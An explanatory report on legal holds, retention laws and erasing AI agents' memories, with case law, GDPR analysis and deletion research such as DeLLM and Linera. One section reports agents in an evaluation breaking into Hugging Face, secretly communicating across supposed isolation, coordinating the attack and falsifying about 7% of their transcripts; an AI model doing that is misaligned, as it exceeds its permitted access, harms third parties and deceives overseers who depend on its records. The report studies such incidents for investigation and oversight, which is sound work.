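A legal hold is an order or duty to keep specified material because a lawsuit or investigation may need it. It suspends any scheduled destruction. Sometimes a judge imposes a hold, but often an organisation's own lawyers send it to staff. They do so because in US courts the duty to preserve evidence starts once a party can reasonably anticipate litigation. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the duty can start well before anyone files a complaint, and that many chatbots delete their history automatically.

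Following a retention schedule does not excuse the loss. In a commentary on the US employment case *EEOC v. Mia Aesthetics Clinic ATL, LLC*, the lawyer Berman (2026) writes that a party "cannot blindly rely on its document destruction policy". In *Goldstein v. Denner* (2024), a hedge fund trader whose phone deleted texts after thirty days left that setting on after receiving a hold. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that the defendants had been at least reckless and imposed sanctions, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley.

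In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the consequences when a party loses irreplaceable electronic information because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The most severe measures, such as telling a jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of it.

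In *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama drew a similar inference from a lawyer's deleted ChatGPT history. The lawyer had filed a brief with four false quotations, and on 20 April the judge ordered him to hand over his chats about the case. He deleted his account three days later. The judge inferred that the chats would have shown ChatGPT inventing the quotations, and suspended him from practising in the district for six months, as eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions* (2026) reports.

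To place a hold on an agent's memories, an office has to copy the relevant ones, with their change history, to a place where nothing can alter them. Switching off the expiry job isn't enough, because before anyone asks for the evidence, the agent may overwrite the memory "lives with sister", merge it into a summary, or leave it unused until a clean-up job removes it. If the office deletes data by destroying encryption keys, it also has to keep the keys to the held items.

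### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

The best-known hold on AI logs comes from copyright lawsuits that The New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT gave users copies of their articles, which makes users' chats potential evidence. OpenAI's policy was to remove a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deleted it.

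In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep all its output logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would, and the news organisations repeated their request. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

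OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of chats, more than enough for a representative sample. Wang refused on 16 May, reasoning that the sample might not be representative because someone who had used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall could hear about the lawsuit and delete those chats.

OpenAI (2025) then objected to the order before the district judge, arguing that the news organisations had no evidence of anyone deleting chats to hide infringement and had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant. It said full compliance would take months of engineering time and break a promise to people who had confided their finances, relationships and business plans. The order also covered the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. API customers could not delete selected logs, which expired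 automatically after 30 days, so they could not have deleted any to hide infringement.

The point about the API is the most convincing, because Wang's reason for the order did not fit logs that nobody had chosen to delete. The argument about sampling is weaker, because nobody could check whether the deleted chats resembled the others without keeping some of them, although a sample might have been enough. OpenAI proposed a way to make this comparison, and Wang endorsed it at a hearing on 27 May but left the order in force. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that she also stressed that the order was "not forever". On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want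 to delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers with zero data retention agreements, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stored. OpenAI put the affected chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

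OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI agreed to keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to preserve future logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains named by the news organisations, wherever the users were. In December 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of chat logs with references to users anonymised, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2026).

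The preservation order also affected people who had never opened ChatGPT. If the housing office had built its agent on OpenAI's API without a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI would have kept the sister message that summer, even if the office had deleted its own copy on schedule. An office that promises applicants deletion by a certain date should therefore tell them that a court can order its suppliers to keep the data longer.

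### Later rulings and guidance in the US

No court appears to have decided whether a party must preserve an agent's lasting memory. The recent rulings concern chats and prompts. In one, a federal judge held that the other side was entitled to the AI prompts an expert's team had used to pick documents for her, because those prompts were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026).

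On 3 December 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. According to Robinson (2026), prosecutors should consider whether a company's records reliably show what people told an AI system to do and what it did. They should also consider whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable given the risks. The guidance creates no new duty to keep records. It is too early to know how prosecutors will treat a company that kept nothing to comply with a privacy law.

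### Laws that set a minimum period

Some laws require firms to keep records for a fixed time, whether or not anyone has sued. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, brokers must keep communications about their business for at least three years. They must store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate the originals. In the EU, the MiFID II directive requires investment firms to keep records of communications about client orders for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. If a broker's agent overwrote its old messages to clients, the broker would break the US rule. It is less clear whether the notes an agent writes for itself count as communications.

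Schedules like the housing office's set the minimum time that public offices must keep records. Wilfully and unlawfully destroying a US federal record is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, and the organisations that use them, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation for the leasing industry.

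High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. The housing agent in Lyon would probably count as high-risk if it assessed claims, but perhaps not if it only answered questions and put documents in order.

### The GDPR's exceptions and the option to restrict

The GDPR allows for duties like these. Under Article 17(3), the right to erasure does not apply to the extent that an organisation needs the data for one of these reasons:

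- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation under EU or member state law, or a public task
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would make this impossible or seriously impair it
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims

Each exception covers only the data needed for its purpose. An appeal about household income justifies keeping the chat about the sister's move, but not a note about when the applicant likes to take calls. An American court order is not a legal obligation under EU or member state law, so a company that wanted to keep European data to comply with one would need another exception, most likely the one for legal claims. This might explain why OpenAI's agreement with the news organisations left out the European chats, although the agreement contains no explanation.

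The AI Act and the GDPR defer to each other on logs. The GDPR exempts data from deletion if another EU law requires an organisation to keep it, and the AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. It is probably safest to keep the logs for six months but leave out unnecessary personal details.

Article 18 offers a middle course between using data and erasing it. A person can require an organisation to restrict her data in four situations:

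- She disputes its accuracy, and the organisation is checking.
- The processing was unlawful, but she prefers restriction to erasure.
- The organisation no longer needs the data, but she needs it for a legal claim.
- She has objected to the processing and is waiting for a decision.

The organisation may then store the data, but needs her consent for almost any other use. The exceptions are legal claims, the protection of another person's rights, and important public interests. Recital 67 suggests moving restricted data to another system or making it unavailable to users. It adds that automated systems should prevent changes to the data.

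It is easy to overlook cases where the only one who still needs the data is the person it describes. An applicant may want the agent's old notes to prove that it misunderstood her, so an office that deletes them promptly could destroy her best evidence.

### How much should organisations keep for safety investigations?

Investigators also use logs to find out why an agent misbehaved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents’ actions and reasoning. They couldn't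 question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. This showed that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. Additional records also helped the investigators correct their mistakes. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts and mistook a recurring word in the messages for the name of a project phase. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, and they learned that the word usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the work.

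A short retention period could have prevented this. The attack ended on 13 July and the third visit began on 15 August, so a strict 30-day limit would have deleted every transcript from the period. The messages were in the cache of a software package repository, and administrators routinely clear caches. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, most transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, and the agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of them.

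Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) make a related argument in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that government agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they create no records of their AI use.

This doesn't mean that every organisation should keep every log. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so their transcripts probably contained little about private individuals. A personal assistant's logs describe the debts, illnesses and quarrels of its users, and of friends who never agreed to be recorded. These logs can be stolen or demanded in litigation. OpenAI told the court that people use ChatGPT more freely when they can control what it keeps, which is plausible even though the company had an obvious interest in arguing it. Under the GDPR, "a future investigation might need it" is as poor a purpose as "assisting the user",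 because it could justify keeping any data indefinitely.

A reasonable compromise is to keep a log of the agent's actions for longer than the content. For six months, the housing office could keep a record of which tool the agent called, when, and for which case, with codes instead of names. It could delete the full prompts after a few weeks, unless a complaint or an alarm put them on hold. These records would not have been enough for METR, whose findings about the agents' motives depended on reading their reasoning. Developers who test new models should therefore keep complete test transcripts for longer, particularly as those transcripts should contain information about few bystanders.

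### An order of precedence

Software can apply these rules in a fixed order:

```
decide(item, today):
    if a legal hold covers item:
        keep it in the hold store; the agent cannot read it
    else if today is before item.legal_minimum:
        if a valid erasure request covers item or item.expiry has passed:
            keep it; the agent cannot read it
        else:
            keep it; the agent can read it for a matching purpose
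    else if a valid erasure request covers item:
        delete it
    else if item.expiry has passed:
        delete it
    else:
        keep it; the agent can read it for a matching purpose
```

An erasure request is valid once a person at the office confirms that a ground in Article 17(1) applies and that no exception in Article 17(3) does. The person's review excludes holds and legal minimums, which the code checks first. The legal minimum field should contain only periods that a law imposes. Otherwise, the office could block every request by entering long periods of its own.

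Suppose it is 2028, and the AI Act's rule on logs applies. In September, the office in Lyon cuts an applicant's benefit because of her sister's income. She appeals in October, and on 10 November she asks the office to erase everything the agent has stored about her. French procedure has no close equivalent of the American legal hold. But the office needs evidence to defend its decision, so its lawyers mark the material about her household as held. The procedure then gives these results.

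| Stored item | Rule that decides | Result | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the chat about the move | Hold | Moved to the hold store | No |
| "Lives with sister since March" | Hold | Moved to the hold store | No |
| Log of a call on 5 September that updated her phone number | Legal minimum | Kept until 5 March 2029 | No |
| "Prefers calls after six" | Erasure request | Deleted | Gone |
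| "Sister still upset about the divorce", stored by mistake | Erasure request | Deleted | Gone |
| "The rent form loads slowly", written on 1 November with a seven-day limit | Scheduled expiry | Deleted | Gone |

The remark about the divorce is still in the transcript, because the office should not edit evidence during an appeal. Staff can black out the remark in any copy they give to others. The office normally has a month to tell the applicant which data it is keeping and why, and to inform her that she can complain to the regulator or go to court.

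The software also has to store her request, or it might return the transcript to the agent's memory once the lawyers lift the hold. Suppose the tribunal rules in January 2029, the time for a further appeal runs out on 15 February, and the lawyers lift the hold that day. The software runs the procedure again and gets past the first test. If a law requires the office to keep evidence for benefit decisions for five years from that date, the agent still can't access the transcript, and the software deletes it on 15 February 2034. If no law sets a minimum, the software deletes it at once.

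The procedure cannot determine how broad a hold should be, so the lawyers must decide. If they had marked everything that mentioned the applicant, her preferred calling time would have stayed in storage needlessly throughout the appeal.

### Why keeping and recalling need separate permissions

If the software can only keep or delete a memory, the office would have to either destroy its evidence or leave it where the agent uses it every day. Suppose the held notes stayed in the agent's ordinary memory, and in December the applicant asked about a different grant. The agent could retrieve "lives with sister since March" and use it in the new file, although the office was keeping the note only for the appeal. The new session history would then contain another copy, which the lawyers might also have to hold. If the applicant told the agent that the note was wrong, it might overwrite the original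 and damage the evidence.

Sometimes the agent still needs part of a held record. If the office pays a reduced benefit during the appeal, the agent needs the current amount to answer questions about it. A clerk can approve a working note that contains the amount and nothing about the sister, while the original stays in the hold store.

In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a litigant gave an AI workspace access to Airbnb's confidential files and argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. On 2 December 2026, the judge ruled that giving access counted as submitting the files, according to Robinson (2026) in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. The litigant had therefore broken a protective order that required him to certify safeguards first. The ruling interprets a single order, but lawyers who hold an opponent's documents under similar terms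 should check those terms before letting an agent search the documents.

To keep the agent out, the office should protect the hold store with a login that the agent's software does not have, and remove the items' embeddings from the search index. Staff working on the appeal can use their own logins.

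## Why does deleting a memory often leave the information behind?

Suppose the housing office's software deletes the note "Sister still upset about the divorce" from the agent's memory. A case summary that the agent wrote last week may still mention the divorce. Even if it doesn't, a note that the sister has gone back to her maiden name would let a reader guess that she divorced. The database may also have only marked the note as deleted and left its contents on the disk.

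The person who asks for a deletion often doesn't know which copies exist. Columbia Journalism Review reports on a study in which chatbots had created 96% of their saved memories without an explicit instruction from the user. About 28% of the memories included information that the GDPR classes as sensitive.

### Copies and clues in the chat history

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, August 2026) showed how three commercial assistants could fail to forget a fact on request. ChatGPT users can delete a whole conversation or an entry in its saved memory, but not a single message. When a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, the fact reappeared in the next exchange. When a user removed a fact from Copilot's "Saved memories" list, Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but used it in a later answer because the original message was still in the chat history.

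Gemini lets users delete single messages. A user told it "I live in Paris" and then asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. The user deleted the statement, the question about the river and Gemini's replies to both, which removed every mention of the city's name. The chat still contained a reply that swimming in the Seine is generally prohibited, and a list of museums that began with the Louvre. When the user asked for help with a job application that required a preferred city, Gemini gave Paris. The user wasn't in France at the time, so the device's location doesn't explain the answer.

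These are single demonstrations, so they don't establish how often such failures happen. But they involved commercial products, and the companies acknowledged Ohrimenko's reports.

### Why a limited context window does not forget

Even if the model sees only the last few messages, those messages may still contain information from older ones. Ohrimenko's counterexample uses a window of five messages. Message 1 gives the user's location. The model can still read it when writing message 4, which includes a clue to the location. When the model answers message 7, the window covers only messages 3 to 7, but message 4 still contains the clue, and the new reply reveals the location again. Each reply can carry the fact into the next window, so the fact can outlast the original message indefinitely. A summary that replaces old messages can also preserve the fact.

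Ohrimenko therefore defines deletion by what the model read. The dependence set of a message *m*, Dep(*m*), contains *m* itself, every reply the model wrote with *m* in its context, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in its context, and so on:

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*r*₁) ∪ … ∪ Dep(*r*ₖ),

where *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the replies that had *m* directly in their context. To delete *m*, the software must remove everything in Dep(*m*) and keep everything else.

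Suppose the user writes the odd-numbered messages and the model the even-numbered ones. If the model read message 1 when it wrote replies 2, 4 and 8, but read only message 5 when it wrote reply 6, then Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 8}. With the five-message window, reply 6 also belongs to the set, because message 1 was still in the window (the paper's example leaves reply 6 out). If the model reads the whole history every time, deleting message 1 means deleting every later reply too.

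The software can find everything derived from a memory only if it has stored links from each derived memory back to the items the model used to write it. These links are the memory's lineage, and a memory together with everything derived from it is its lineage closure. This definition is deliberately cautious, since deleting the closure removes a reply even if the model ignored the deleted message when writing it. Ohrimenko suggests looser versions, such as removing only direct replies, for applications where full deletion would be too burdensome.

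### Deleting along the links

DeLLM, Ohrimenko's test system, stores all messages in a database. For each new question, it gives the model at most five of them, chosen by similarity, and then links each one to the reply. This limit keeps the dependence sets small. When the user asks for a deletion, DeLLM searches for matching messages, follows the links forward and removes everything it reaches. It doesn't save the request, because saving "forget that I live in Paris" would store the fact again.

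One test used 100 invented people with ten personal facts each, and another used facts about fictional authors. The comparison system kept the whole conversation and told the model to remove things when asked. The table shows the percentage of questions about the deleted facts that each system still answered correctly.

| System | Personal facts, GPT-4.1-nano | Personal facts, GPT-5-nano | Author facts, GPT-4.1-nano | Author facts, GPT-5-nano |
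|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation kept, model told to forget | 96 | 98.5 | 70 | 95 |
| DeLLM | 2.5 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| No memory at all | 1 | 1.7 | 32.5 | 35 |

DeLLM behaved almost like a system that had never stored the facts. Telling the model to forget had very little effect, and GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the author facts rose from 89% to 95% after the deletion requests. Ohrimenko suggests that this happened because the requests repeated the facts closer to the questions.

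Deletion did not reduce DeLLM's accuracy on the facts that users wanted to keep. The limit of five messages, however, lowered accuracy on a separate set of long conversations. DeLLM answered 79% of those questions correctly with GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 84% when the model received every message, and 69% with GPT-5-nano, compared with 76%.

A simpler method is to search for text that resembles the deletion request and delete whatever matches. In a test on 20 of the invented people, a similarity threshold of 0.2 left 9% of the deleted facts recoverable and cut accuracy on the other facts from 100% to 86%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 made deletion as thorough as DeLLM's, but accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%. The right threshold also varied between datasets, so an office couldn't rely on a single setting.

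DeLLM links user messages to the replies that used them, but not to other user messages. In the Paris example, if the user had also written "I usually run next to river Seine", that message would survive unless the search happened to match it. The housing applicant could reveal her sister's divorce in the same way, through two remarks that the agent never connected. The experiments also assumed that users identify exactly what to remove. They tested deletion with direct questions, where the agent can more easily avoid revealing deleted information than when it handles a request like the one for a job application.

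### Recovering a deleted secret

An agent that answers correctly after a deletion could have guessed the answer or learned it in training. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) rules out both explanations by testing agents in pairs. One agent receives a made-up secret, such as a private code, writes a summary of its records, and then has the record containing the secret deleted. The other goes through the same steps with a harmless message in place of the secret. If only the first agent can produce the secret, it must have come from the earlier exposure. Auditors could use the same design on real systems.

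The main test used 200 pairs and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A single question, "What is my" followed by the name of the secret, recovered the secret from 68% of the exposed agents and none of the twins. In a second set of 200 pairs with unfamiliar templates and vocabulary, the rates were 64% and zero. More elaborate strategies of up to ten questions raised recovery to about 74%. Across all the strategies, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question.

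The summary in this test copied the records word for word, and the deletion step was designed to skip it, so the secret was certain to survive. The result shows that a model will readily reveal a deleted secret that remains in a summary, but not how often real summaries contain one. Agents that stored only the raw records revealed nothing after deletion.

Another experiment is more informative because no complete copy of the secret remained. Each secret had three parts (a region, a word and a number) in separate notes, and the memory included the rule for joining them. Saleh and colleagues tested Qwen, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium on two sets of 104 pairs each.

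| What the memory still contained | Exposed agents that gave the full secret |
|---|---|
| The complete secret | 54–100% |
| All three parts, in separate notes | 62–99% |
| The region and the word, but not the number | 0% |
| Nothing, after deletion of the full lineage closure | 0% |

The twins never produced the secret. Qwen recovered it more often from the parts than from a complete copy, so the rates probably depend partly on how a model handles a particular prompt. The main test also included secrets split across several records, and no questioning strategy recovered any of them. The later experiment supplied every part and the rule, which makes the task much easier than most inference from an agent's notes.

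When the number was missing, the models never recovered the full secret, but they still revealed the region in 66% to 100% of cases. Part of a fact can be enough to harm a housing applicant. For example, the words "sister", "lawyer" and "maiden name" suggest a divorce even without the word "divorce".

The study also showed how a scoring error can hide a leak. The original instructions were to put the answer inside a nested field, but the scoring program looked for it one level up. Mistral and Phi-3 therefore scored zero, although 77 and 78 of their 104 replies in one set contained the secret. When the instructions matched the program, measured recovery rose to 72% and 75%. Qwen's fell from 70% to 62% with the same change, so the error can also overstate recovery. A developer who looked only at the scores could have concluded that Mistral and Phi-3 retained nothing, so testers also need to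 keep and search the raw replies.

An agent can also save a secret again after recovering it. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that blocked every attempt to write the exact secret back to memory. It could not prevent the earlier disclosure, and new sessions could still find the secret in the old summary. Qwen later produced the secret in all 76 matched cases without the filter, compared with 64 with it. The effect was small and inconsistent for the other two models.

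Deleting the full lineage closure reduced recovery to zero wherever the researchers tried it. But the benchmark stored a complete list of sources for every summary, which few real systems do. The models are small and date from 2024, and a secret code is much easier to score than a fact about someone's family, which a model can express in many ways. The study also had no third agent that kept the secret, so it can't show how much deletion reduced recovery. Larger models are unlikely to avoid the problem, given what ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini did in Ohrimenko's demonstrations.

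### What stays on the disk

Even if an agent can no longer find or infer a fact, someone with access to its files may be able to. Many vector databases, which store embeddings for search, link each embedding to its nearest neighbours so that a search can move quickly from one to the next. Removing an embedding would break some of these links, so the software often leaves it in the files, marks it as deleted and omits it from search results. This is called soft deletion.

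In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia passages in the database ChromaDB and then deleted 500. Ordinary queries no longer returned the deleted entries, but the researchers extracted all 500 embeddings from the index file, practically unchanged. They also extracted the embeddings from the search library FAISS, where they used a type of index that has no delete function. They couldn't read the files of a third system, Weaviate, but its storage grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletions, which suggests but doesn't prove that the embeddings were still there.

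A program called Vec2Text can partly turn an embedding back into text. It guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding and revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the original. From the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. From 1,000 invented patient records, it recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or record numbers.

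Recovery was much worse in other conditions. Vec2Text reconstructed almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers retrained it on medical text, and it did poorly on embeddings from OpenAI's model. When the researchers chose 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, it recovered at least one name or place from only nine of them. So a stolen index would not currently give a thief a readable copy of most files. But the embeddings can stay on the disk for years, and reconstruction software may improve before they are erased.

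Images were easier to identify than text. A simple classifier matched 99% of the deleted face embeddings to the right person by comparing them with the remaining photographs. An agent that stores embeddings of applicants' identity photos would therefore create a greater risk than one that stores only text.

Deleted embeddings can also affect searches, because they remain on the paths that connect the other embeddings. In a test with FAISS, 95% of nearest-neighbour lists differed between soft deletion and true removal. A deleted note about the sister could therefore influence which other notes the agent finds, even though the agent can't read it.

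Rebuilding the index without the deleted entries removes them from the current file but not from earlier copies. Chakraborttii and colleagues instead encrypted the deleted embeddings and destroyed the key, after which Vec2Text recovered nothing. This doesn't protect earlier, unencrypted copies either. To protect its backups, an office would have to encrypt the embeddings before the first backup and keep the keys out of the backups.

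Ordinary databases can also leave deleted data behind. SQLite, which many apps use, normally marks a deleted row's space as free without overwriting it, so the contents may be readable until new data replaces them. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *Researchers develop a new forensic tool that can recover deleted AI chats* that Georgia Tech researchers have built a tool that recovers deleted conversations from local AI apps and turns them back into a working session.

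Restoring a backup can also bring back a deleted memory. If the housing office deletes a note on Tuesday and restores Monday's backup after a failure on Friday, the agent can read the note again. The office needs a separate list of deletions, without the deleted content, so the software can repeat those deletions after a restore.

### What "deleted" can mean

A promise to delete something could have at least four meanings.

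| Meaning | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | The user no longer sees the item, though the model may still receive it | A fact removed from Copilot's list but still in the chat history |
| Not retrievable | The software no longer gives the item to the model | An embedding that ChromaDB has marked as deleted |
| Not inferable | Nothing the model can still read reveals the information | A secret whose copies and parts are all gone from the agent's memory |
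| Physically gone | Nobody can recover the item from a disk, log or backup | A file that the office has overwritten everywhere |

An item can meet a later description in the table without meeting an earlier one. In *AfterDeleteBench*, the original record was no longer in the store, but the model could still recover the secret from the summary. Conversely, DeLLM's definition of deletion allows the software to mark messages as unavailable, which would hide them from the model but leave them on the disk.

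How thoroughly the office should delete an item depends on why it is deleting it. Evidence under a legal hold should remain intact in storage, but the agent should be unable to retrieve it. If the applicant changes her preferred calling time, it is usually enough for the agent to stop retrieving the old one. If the sister has a valid claim to erasure, the office should stop the agent from retrieving her data and also erase it from the disk, including any copies in summaries. Copies in backups should be erased as the backups expire.

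The hardest promise to make is that nobody can infer a deleted fact, because a model combines the remaining notes with what it learned in training. After the deletions, nothing in Gemini's chat linked the Seine to Paris, but the model could still connect them from its training. The office can question the agent about the divorce after deleting the notes, but a good result covers only the questions that staff thought to ask.

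## What does it take to delete everything derived from a memory?

To delete the note about the sister's divorce completely, the housing office's software has to remove every summary, fact and embedding that the agent wrote from it. Ding and colleagues call this deletion propagation and list it among five properties that an agent with lasting memory should preserve. Saleh and colleagues could propagate deletions because their benchmark stored a complete list of sources for each summary. A real system has to build that list while the agent works, and its contents depend on what the software counts as a source.

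### Two rules for recording lineage

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) compares two rules for choosing a derived memory's "parents", the items the agent wrote it from. Under the sound rule, the parents are everything the model could see when it wrote the memory, including the new messages, any earlier messages in the prompt and any memories the software had retrieved. Ohrimenko's DeLLM applies the same rule to an assistant's replies. Under the attributed rule, the parents are only the items the model seems to have used. The paper tests a version of this rule that selects the three items whose embeddings are closest to the new memory's.

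Suppose the housing agent reads 25 messages and writes a case summary that ends "Avoid asking about the former husband". The sound rule records all 25 messages as parents. The attributed rule might record three messages about the move and omit the one about the divorce, because most of the summary concerns household income.

Only the sound rule guarantees that the remaining memories don't depend on the divorce message. If a memory is outside the message's lineage closure, the prompt used to write it contained neither the message nor anything derived from it. This holds for any model, since the software only has to record what went into the prompt. The attributed rule relies on a guess about what influenced the model, and a wrong guess leaves information behind.

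Even under the sound rule, a fact can survive deletion because the model knows it from training, the applicant repeated it in another message, or someone copied it beforehand. A tool that bypasses the recording software when it reads the memory also creates unrecorded links.

Attributed links may still be good enough for corrections. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected false facts in the memory of a simulated supply-chain assistant, then checked which stored conclusions had become wrong. In the longest chains of reasoning, links chosen by a model reached only about half of the memories derived from a corrected fact, but at least 95% of the wrong ones. The same number of random links, with the same accuracy, reached about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

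Conclusions often have more support than they need. If either of two payslips is enough to show that an applicant qualifies, correcting one of them doesn't change the answer. But a note about the decision may quote a figure from that payslip, and the figure would remain in the note after the office erased the payslip. An office could store both attributed and sound links, and use the attributed ones for corrections and the sound ones for erasure.

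### Keys that follow the lineage

Cryptographic erasure means encrypting data and later destroying the key, which leaves only unreadable text on the disk. A July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards agency NIST, notes that this may be the only viable way to purge cloud storage, because customers can't reach the physical disks. But if every item has its own independent key, destroying the key to a message leaves a summary of it readable. Linera, a system by Ameur and colleagues, instead computes the key of each derived memory from the keys of the memories it came from.

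In their example, a user called Alice mentions her new door code, 74200, to her assistant. The agent summarises the day's messages that evening and also saves the code as a separate fact. The following week, it uses the summary to write an entry in her profile. Linera works in four steps:

1. The software gives Alice's message a random tag, computes a key from the tag and a master key, and encrypts the message.
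2. When the agent writes the summary and the fact, the software computes a key for each from the keys of everything the model saw.
3. The key of the profile entry depends on the summary's key, and so indirectly on the message's key.
4. When Alice asks the assistant to forget the message, the software changes the master key so that it can no longer produce the message's key. Nobody can then compute the keys of the summary, the fact or the profile entry.

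If *F*(*S*, *t*) is the value that the master key *S* gives for the tag *t*, the keys are

*k*(message) = *F*(*S*, *t*₁)

*k*(summary) = *H*(*k*(message), …, *F*(*S*, *t*₂)),

where *H* is a one-way function and the dots stand for the keys of the other messages from that day. The last term lets Alice delete a faulty summary without deleting the messages behind it.

*F* is a puncturable pseudorandom function. Its outputs look random to anyone without the master key, and the software can replace the master key with one that produces every output except a chosen one. Linera builds it as a tree, in which a one-way function turns a secret starting number into two new numbers, then turns each of those into two more, and so on. A tree with three levels ends in eight keys, labelled 000 to 111. To forget key 011, the software destroys it and every number above it. It keeps the numbers at positions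 1, 00 and 010, which are enough to compute the other seven keys. Nobody can work backwards from the remaining numbers to the destroyed ones. Linera's tree has 32 levels, enough for about four billion keys.

Every copy of the summary, including those in backups, becomes unreadable at once, without the software having to find them. Linera also encrypts embeddings in groups, under keys that depend on every item in the group. After a deletion, it rebuilds the group without the forgotten items, and the old version can't be decrypted. In a test with a million stored items, a deletion took about 9 milliseconds.

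This protection fails if someone still has the old master key, so the office can't put that key in its ordinary backups. Ameur and colleagues suggest a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and resists tampering. The office would then need a second device in case the first fails, and would have to apply every deletion to both. An attacker could still see that a deleted item existed, when the software stored it, and how many memories came from it.

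Linera could also destroy evidence. If lawyers have placed a hold on a case summary and the office erases one of the messages it was derived from, the summary becomes unreadable too. To prevent this, the software has to copy held items to the hold store, encrypted under independent keys, before it changes the master key.

### How many secrets survive?

To test Linera, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations from a public benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, wrote one set of memories by summarising whole sessions with the help of earlier summaries, and another by extracting facts from four messages at a time. The researchers then deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker every file and the current keys.

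The attacker could search readable memories or the raw files for a secret, or use the embeddings to pick the true sentence out of 100 candidates. A secret counted as leaked even if a readable memory mentioned only its topic.

| Method of deletion | Secrets leaked, whole sessions | Secrets leaked, four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 | 70 |
| Separate key for each item | 67 | 69 |
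| Linera with the attributed rule | 13 | 0 |
| Linera with the sound rule | 0 | 0 |

Separate keys removed the traces on the disk, but all 67 secrets in the second row leaked through the model's own copies. The model had written 60 of the 71 secrets word for word into a summary or fact. A larger model might copy more or fewer secrets, which would change the first three rows but not the last.

The researchers also found that Mem0, a widely used memory system, copies the text of a deleted memory into a separate history table. They gave version 2.2.1 six messages containing three secrets, and it wrote 11 memories from them. They then searched for the memories about the secrets and deleted all three matches. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files. In a run with 60 messages, Mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, and six secrets remained in the history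 database. A history table is useful for undoing mistakes, but a user who deletes a memory is unlikely to expect the system to keep its text.

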